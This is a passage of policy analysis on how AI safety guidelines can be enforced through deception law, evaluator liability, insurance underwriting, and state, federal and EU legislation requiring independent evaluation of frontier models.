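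A promise to "take safety seriously" is hard to enforce because it is vague. A consortium could therefore require each member to publish a precise statement, such as "We tested this model under version 2 of the guideline before release, and an outside evaluator ran the tests." If the statement were false, the FTC, a state attorney general or, in some states, a customer could sue. Investors might also have a claim if a listed company had repeated the statement to them.

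Deception law doesn't apply to a company that makes no claim. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to say as little as possible about its testing, which would leave the public worse informed. Membership rules or purchasing contracts that require the statement would fix this for the companies they cover. Enforcement also depends on officials' priorities, and the FTC may hesitate to sue companies that its chairman is working with through the White House task force.

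### When the evaluator is wrong

If an evaluator carelessly misses a flaw and people get hurt, the developer might sue the evaluator for breach of contract, although that contract would probably limit the evaluator's liability. The victims would have no contract with the evaluator, and American courts have long hesitated to let strangers sue over a negligent report. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court mostly protected an accounting firm from a lender that had relied on its audit, because otherwise one careless mistake could expose an auditor to unlimited claims from people it had never heard of.

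Courts have been more willing to hold certifiers responsible for physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligently endorsing them. French courts have held the German certifier TÜV Rheinland liable to women with defective breast implants, although it had certified the manufacturer's quality system and not the implants. A firm that certifies an AI developer's management system might face a similar claim after an accident.

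Even a body that only writes guidelines can be liable. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a man had caught HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984. The association had advised against a test that would have screened out some infected donors, and blood banks generally followed its advice. New Jersey's supreme court upheld a verdict that made the association pay about $405,000, its 30% share of the damages. Other courts have refused to hold a standards body responsible when it had no control over the companies that used its standards. A consortium would therefore face more legal risk as its guidelines gained influence, much as it would under antitrust law.

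These claims could bankrupt an evaluator. An evaluator held liable for 10% of a $500 million loss would owe $50 million, more than nine times METR's net assets at the end of 2024. Kalkar and colleagues report that a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This protection would help small organisations enter the field and would stop developers from suing evaluators to punish them for harsh reports.

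It would also protect a careless evaluator that passed everyone. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet argued in 2025 that auditors should face legal consequences for negligence. They were opposing a bill on AI auditors, so the demand may have been partly tactical, but it was fair. SB 813's final text gives evaluators no immunity.

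Lawmakers could bar developers from suing an evaluator over an honest report, while letting injured people sue a grossly careless evaluator for up to, say, ten times its fee. The evaluator could insure against a risk of that size. Combining immunity for evaluators with a safe harbour for the developers they approve would be much worse, because a victim might then have nobody to sue.

### How an insurer turns a guideline into a price

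A company that fears a lawsuit can pay an insurer to take on the risk, and the insurer then has its own reason to care about the company's testing. Tomei and colleagues give an example from commercial property, where owners facing higher premiums installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Insurance for an AI product could work in a similar way:

1. The insurer works out the exposure, meaning what the product could do wrong, how many people it could affect and how much they could claim. A chatbot that answers questions about parcels has less exposure than an agent that can move money.
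2. An underwriter, who decides whether to accept the risk, asks which model the product uses, who tested it, what it can do without human approval and what has gone wrong before. A certificate under a known guideline can replace many of these questions.
3. The insurer sets a price, a limit on what it will pay and a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears.
4. It writes exclusions for losses it won't cover, such as those from a model the customer changed without retesting.
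5. It may inspect the product during the policy and raise the price or decline to renew if the controls have slipped.

Suppose a policy pays up to $10 million, and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 2% a year. Its expected payout is $200,000 a year. If it wants claims to equal 60% of premiums, leaving the rest for expenses and profit, it charges an annual premium of $200,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $333,000. If following a guideline cuts the chance of a claim to 1.2%, the premium falls to $200,000. A customer would then save money by spending $100,000 a year on the required tests, because its premium would fall by about $133,000.

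Customers pay more than their expected loss because they dislike uncertainty. Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula in which the value of an uncertain investment is its average return minus λ × σ, where σ measures how widely the results vary and λ measures how much the company dislikes that variation. For a 1% chance of losing $500 million, the average loss is $5 million and σ is about $50 million. A company with a λ of 0.1 would therefore pay up to about $10 million to insure against this risk. A very rich company with a λ near zero would pay little more than $5 million, and might not buy insurance at all.

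Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, insurers raised prices and began refusing customers that didn't use basic protections such as a second login step. Tomei and colleagues are optimistic about this market. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical, arguing in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make their customers safer, because good advice is expensive to produce and competitors can copy it. A consortium could reduce that problem by giving all insurers the same tested guideline. Insurance can also make customers less careful, since the insurer pays for accidents, which is one reason policies have deductibles.

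### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Many older liability policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover a chatbot's mistakes even though the insurer hadn't priced the risk. Insurers have begun to address this. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies to remove cover for injury, damage or certain other harms arising from the technology.

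The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions. Berkley's wording would have excluded claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would probably become more common, but told the newspaper it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

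A blanket exclusion does nothing to enforce a guideline, because careful and careless customers both lose their cover. But it does create demand for specialist policies, and the companies selling them have reason to ask for evidence. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 after assessing each customer's model. Its policy can pay out if a model gets worse, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. This kind of policy is useful for enforcing guidelines because the insurer can't write it without a test of the model.

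The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in July 2025, ties insurance to a guideline most directly. It was co-founded by METR's former chief operating officer. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks its controls, and testers try to make its agent fail. The certificate lasts a year, with further tests at least every quarter. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it had obtained insurance for them based on the certification.

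This arrangement resembles the early Underwriters Laboratories, as long as the certifier's backers also pay for the losses. A firm that earns commission on each policy while another insurer pays the claims has less reason to fail an applicant. AIUC-1 covers businesses' AI agents, but not the dangerous abilities of the frontier models underneath them. Public claims data is still too limited to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

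### Losses that insurers can't carry

Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, but there have been few claims involving AI. If 300 insured companies go a year without a claim, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1% a year, or a tenth of that. An insurer can't offer an accurate discount for following a guideline when it can't tell a safe group of customers from a lucky one. Old claims also become less useful for setting prices when the models change every few months.

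The problem is worse because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with $10 million limits, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the failures all come from one flaw in a shared model, it has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average annual loss is the same, but few insurers could survive paying $10 billion at once. An executive at Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at the same time.

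The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources gave a lower figure. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. The newspaper also reported that both companies had considered setting aside investors' money for future claims. A developer that insures itself still has a reason to avoid losses, but no underwriter asks about its tests or charges it more for skipping them.

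Nuclear power shows how a government can make insurance available when a potential loss is too large for private insurers. In 1957 they would cover only $60 million per reactor, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability. Today each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner has to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each owner has money at stake in the others' safety, and the industry's mutual insurer, as noted earlier, required membership of the industry's institute. A similar pool for AI would need a law, and with so few frontier developers, each one's share would be very large. The cap also leaves the public to bear any losses above it.

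In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers take account of disasters that no company could pay for. Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases where the same failure could easily have caused a catastrophe, so developers would pay for the risk while they still could. He also suggested compulsory insurance. To set the extra damages, however, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts disagree enormously about it.

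Some harms never lead to a successful claim because nobody can trace them to a particular model. A criminal may use several models to plan an attack, or run one with downloadable weights on a private computer. In such cases, liability does little to correct developers' underspending on tests. A consortium could help investigators trace harms by recommending in its guidelines that developers keep records of what their models do. But claimants could use those records against developers, so the least careful developers would have the most reason to refuse.

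## Legislation that borrows guidelines or requires evaluation

Lawsuits and insurance mostly respond to harm that someone can trace and price, while a legislature can require developers to act before harm occurs. But few legislators know how to test a frontier model, and a testing method written into a statute would soon be out of date. Several recent AI laws therefore leave much of the technical detail to outside guidelines and evaluators, which gives a consortium a way to influence what the law requires.

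### Four ways to borrow a guideline

A legislature can name a guideline in a statute, so that breaking the guideline breaks the law. States did this with the engineers' boiler code. If the statute names version 2, legislators know what they have approved, but developers may still have to follow version 2 after the consortium has replaced it. If the statute names "the latest version", the consortium can change the law by revising the guideline. US federal agencies generally have to name a fixed edition.

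A law can also set a broad duty, such as managing catastrophic risks, and accept compliance with a guideline as proof that a developer has met that duty. Developers may use another method but have to show that it is good enough. Most will probably follow the guideline because that is easier than arguing with a regulator. The consortium then has much of a lawmaker's influence, although its guidelines remain officially voluntary and may attract less scrutiny than a law would.

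State designation makes a private evaluator more accountable, because the state decides who is qualified, can demand reports, and can withdraw its approval. A consortium could apply for designation itself or write the guidelines that applicants use. The state's approval covers the evaluator but not each of its findings.

Finally, a law can require an audit and leave the method to private standards, perhaps with a phrase like "generally accepted auditing standards". This may give a consortium the most influence with the least accountability. If auditors adopt its guideline, developers have to satisfy it, although no official has approved the text or named the consortium.

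### Private bodies and public law

Voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad law, but not a consortium's drafting committee. Companies on the committee may also have to follow the rules they write, which gives them a reason to make the rules easy for themselves or hard for their rivals. The early version of California's SB 813 delegated a lot to private certifiers. It let them write their own plans and, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, barred the attorney general from modifying those plans.

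The US Constitution limits Congress's power to let private groups set binding rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set terms that bound other producers. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone and internet subsidy scheme in which a private company helps calculate the charges, because the federal regulator makes the final decision. A federal law that borrowed a consortium's guideline would therefore be less likely to be struck down if an agency had to approve each version.

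People should also be able to read the rules that bind them, but many standards bodies charge for copies. The EU's highest court held in 2024 that the public interest required free access to a set of toy-safety standards because they formed part of EU law. Hassabis's plan for secret tests raises a related problem, since a developer could lose the right to sell a model by failing a test it had never seen. A law could require the criteria to be published while the questions stay secret, as with school exams.

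The case for borrowing guidelines is mainly practical. Without outside help, a government would have to write and update all the tests itself, and CAISI has struggled to keep a director. The objection to borrowing is strongest when a law refers to whatever the industry currently accepts, and much weaker when officials approve a fixed, public version after hearing from people outside the industry.

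### Four state laws compared

By the autumn of 2026, three states had passed laws that govern or require independent AI evaluation. California passed two, and only Illinois required developers to undergo audits. Virginia also passed a law, but Kalkar and colleagues report that it only orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

| Law | Who must act | Who pays | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
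| California SB 813 | A state agency must set criteria for IVOs by January 2028. Developers need not use one. | A developer may pay its IVO at market rates. | The IVO can lose its designation. |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register from January 2029. | Auditors pay annual fees to the state. | The state can remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. |
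| Connecticut HB 5222 | A state department must run a pilot. IVOs and developers choose whether to join. | The state runs the pilot from available funds. | An IVO can lose its approval, and a developer its verification. |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. | Developers pay for the audit and share the state's costs. | The developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. |

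### California: choosing and registering evaluators

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

A more ambitious mid-2026 version separated minimum legal standards from advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and would have required IVOs to have expertise in judging whether a model substantially exceeded the minimum. The final text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, drops that scheme. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the state decides whether the applicant is competent and independent. A small evaluator could save a lot of work by adopting a consortium's guideline.

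The state must also form working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems, but they will be advising on who may evaluate their employers. IVOs will have to report every year on their methods and any changes in funding that affect their independence.

When the state writes its criteria, it must consider whether an IVO depends operationally on the company it assesses. METR's investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident could be a difficult case. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, for a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The state will have to decide whether an evaluator that needs such help is independent enough.

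AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it might not cover a simple test of a model's hacking ability. Auditors don't have to pass an exam to register. They tell the state which standards they use, and the state publishes this information with a warning that publication isn't an endorsement. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, so a consortium's guideline could become binding on auditors if enough of them used it.

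The law is stricter about job negotiations than the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. It bars people working on an audit from negotiating for a job with the company they are auditing, which one METR evaluator did during an assessment of Anthropic. Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's independence rules by following their profession's rules, which include the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private association. California therefore already accepts compliance with a private code as proof of meeting a legal duty.

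The registry could be expensive for small evaluators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported costs of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 50 auditors had to split that equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The final version may cost less, and the state could subsidise it.

### Connecticut: a pilot with two bill numbers

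Connecticut's current pilot is in HB 5222, though some accounts place it in SB 5. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that section 47 of HB 5222 repealed and replaced section 33 of SB 5. HB 5222 became law on 19 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026).

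The replacement also changed what evaluators check. SB 5 would have had them check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, but HB 5222 has them check models against standards that reflect best practices. The act has each applicant propose an acceptable level of risk, ways to measure it and a target, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the standards as set by the state. Applicants must also describe how their methods fit with guidance from bodies such as NIST and ISO.

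This gives private evaluators a lot of freedom to decide what counts as safe, but the state can revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. Few oversight schemes tie an evaluator's approval so directly to later outcomes. The weak point is funding. The Connecticut General Assembly told the department to run the pilot "within available appropriations", and judging the applicants' technical methods would be hard without extra staff.

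### Illinois: an annual audit

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York passed a similar law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, builds on California's law and adds a compulsory audit.

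The audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the act's text, the audit duty and the duty to publish and follow a safety plan both begin in January 2028. Only some provisions, such as the requirement to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, begin in January 2027, although DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives that date for most of the act.

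An audit works as follows:

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The developer provides all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read it on site and restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describes any important failures and assesses its internal controls.
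4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed its plan, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak plan could still pass the audit. But the plan must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which a consortium could supply. If the plan commits the developer to testing every model under a consortium's guideline, skipping a test could break the law. The developer could later weaken the plan, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

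The act gives the developer a lot of discretion. It doesn't define a "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic would rule out an auditor. DLA Piper also notes that state officials have no explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows, but an outsider can't tell whether each one was necessary.

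The penalties are also fairly weak. In the earlier example, following a guideline cost a developer $60 million by delaying a release for a month. A purely self-interested company wouldn't wait that long to avoid a $3 million penalty, even if the penalty were certain, although it might wait to avoid a public lawsuit by the attorney general.

The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois requirement with the annual audits that the largest online platforms must pay for under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission later issued detailed rules on how auditors should do that work, while Illinois refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist in accounting but not yet in AI safety auditing, so a consortium that published a usable method before 2028 could strongly influence the first audits.

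Illinois can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as its own act, including on independent audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. A developer that did so and broke the document's terms would violate the Illinois act, even if the document was otherwise voluntary. A private consortium's guideline wouldn't qualify unless a federal agency adopted it.

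### Three proposals for a federal law

Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would have IVOs, licensed mainly by CAISI, audit frontier developers twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would also require assessments every six months, by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. Anthropic circulated a third proposal, which Politico published on 16 October and which would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

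None of the three was law in October 2026, and the first and third were still drafts. The FRONTIER AI Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Licensing would let the government reject unqualified evaluators and remove careless ones. Without licensing, developers have more freedom to pick whichever evaluator suits them. But the licensing authority would need enough experts to judge the applicants, and CAISI might not have them. CAISI also has a duty to promote American AI. An administration that disliked an evaluator's findings could threaten its licence, so Congress would need to limit the grounds for revocation and allow appeals.

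Anthropic's draft also sets a high bar for government action. Kalkar and colleagues report that an evaluation would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. The harm would have to reach 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Illinois act uses similar figures but doesn't require the danger to be imminent. According to The Next Web, the government would also have to prove its case in court before it could block a model. That requirement would protect developers from arbitrary orders. But months before anyone tried to use a model to build a weapon, an evaluator might show that it could help them do so, and a court might not consider that danger imminent.

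The Great American AI Act and Anthropic's draft would both override some state laws. Developers can reasonably argue that they shouldn't have to satisfy fifty different sets of rules for one model. DLA Piper's comparison somewhat weakens that argument, because it finds the laws in California, New York and Illinois similar enough to form an emerging "de facto national standard". Replacing those laws with a weaker federal one could also eliminate the only compulsory audit, which Illinois requires. Anthropic said its draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states add to it, but developers would lose some of the uniformity they want.

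### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives guidelines force mainly by accepting adherence to them as proof of compliance with the law. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's power to fine them began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

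The act doesn't describe the tests in detail. Independent experts led the drafting of a code of practice, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they are meeting their duties, while others have to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, though it still has to obey the act.

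The code generally requires outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a consortium that trained and approved more of them would make that exception harder to use.

The code is meant to be used until harmonised standards are ready. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write those standards, and a standard gains legal effect once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers. Companies help write the standards, but the Commission decides whether to accept them.

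Waiting for private standards can delay a law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. The standards ran late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. A consortium whose members opposed a law could cause a similar delay by working slowly.

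The EU backs its borrowed guidelines with the powers of the Commission, which can evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The Next Web reports that Europe also appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

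The code's effect on models sold outside Europe is less clear. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a version with weaker safeguards for other markets would be expensive. The second view seems more plausible for safeguards built in during training than for reports or filters that a developer can leave out in some countries.

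The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February and separate from the audit law, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published safety plans and reports. The bill would count developers as meeting those conditions if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements.

### Does self-regulation lead to law or delay it?

Some AI laws have built on voluntary practice. Anthropic published a plan for managing severe risks in 2023, and other developers followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such plans, and California's SB 53 made them a legal duty the next year. Legislators could see that the plans were practical, and the companies had already done much of the work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that SB 53 should produce evidence for later policies, and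 notes that it has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois.

The companies also influenced the law's requirements. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own plans but doesn't set a maximum level of risk. Voluntary bodies may therefore make a law more likely but also bring it closer to what the industry prefers.

Experiments suggest that voluntary programmes can reduce pressure for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about environmental programmes that companies had adopted voluntarily. Even modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If AI works the same way, a consortium could weaken support for legislation more if it persuaded Meta to join.

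Online privacy in the United States is a discouraging precedent. In the late 1990s, the FTC advised Congress to give self-regulation a chance, partly because of seals like TRUSTe's. In 2000, it found that only about 8% of a random sample of commercial websites carried a privacy seal, and a divided commission asked for a law. A new chairman dropped the request the following year, and Congress still hadn't passed a general privacy law by 2025. Self-regulation gave opponents of a law a respectable reason to wait, though legislators also disagreed about lawsuits and about overriding state laws.

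Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found many AI policies, but only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none legally required model developers to undergo evaluation, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found. A country without a frontier developer may doubt that it could enforce such a requirement, so these findings don't prove that voluntary measures delayed legislation.

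The White House accord could encourage legislation or discourage it. Amodei called it a start, but members of Congress who don't want to regulate can now point to the companies' promises. Illinois and California passed their laws before the accord, so those laws don't show how legislators will react to it.

A legislature can reduce the risk of delay by deciding in advance what happens when the voluntary stage ends. Connecticut's pilot ends on 31 March 2031, and if legislators do nothing, no requirement replaces it. They could instead have made evaluations compulsory from that date unless the legislature voted to stop them. Developers would then have a reason to help make the pilot work, because delay alone would no longer protect them from compulsory evaluation.
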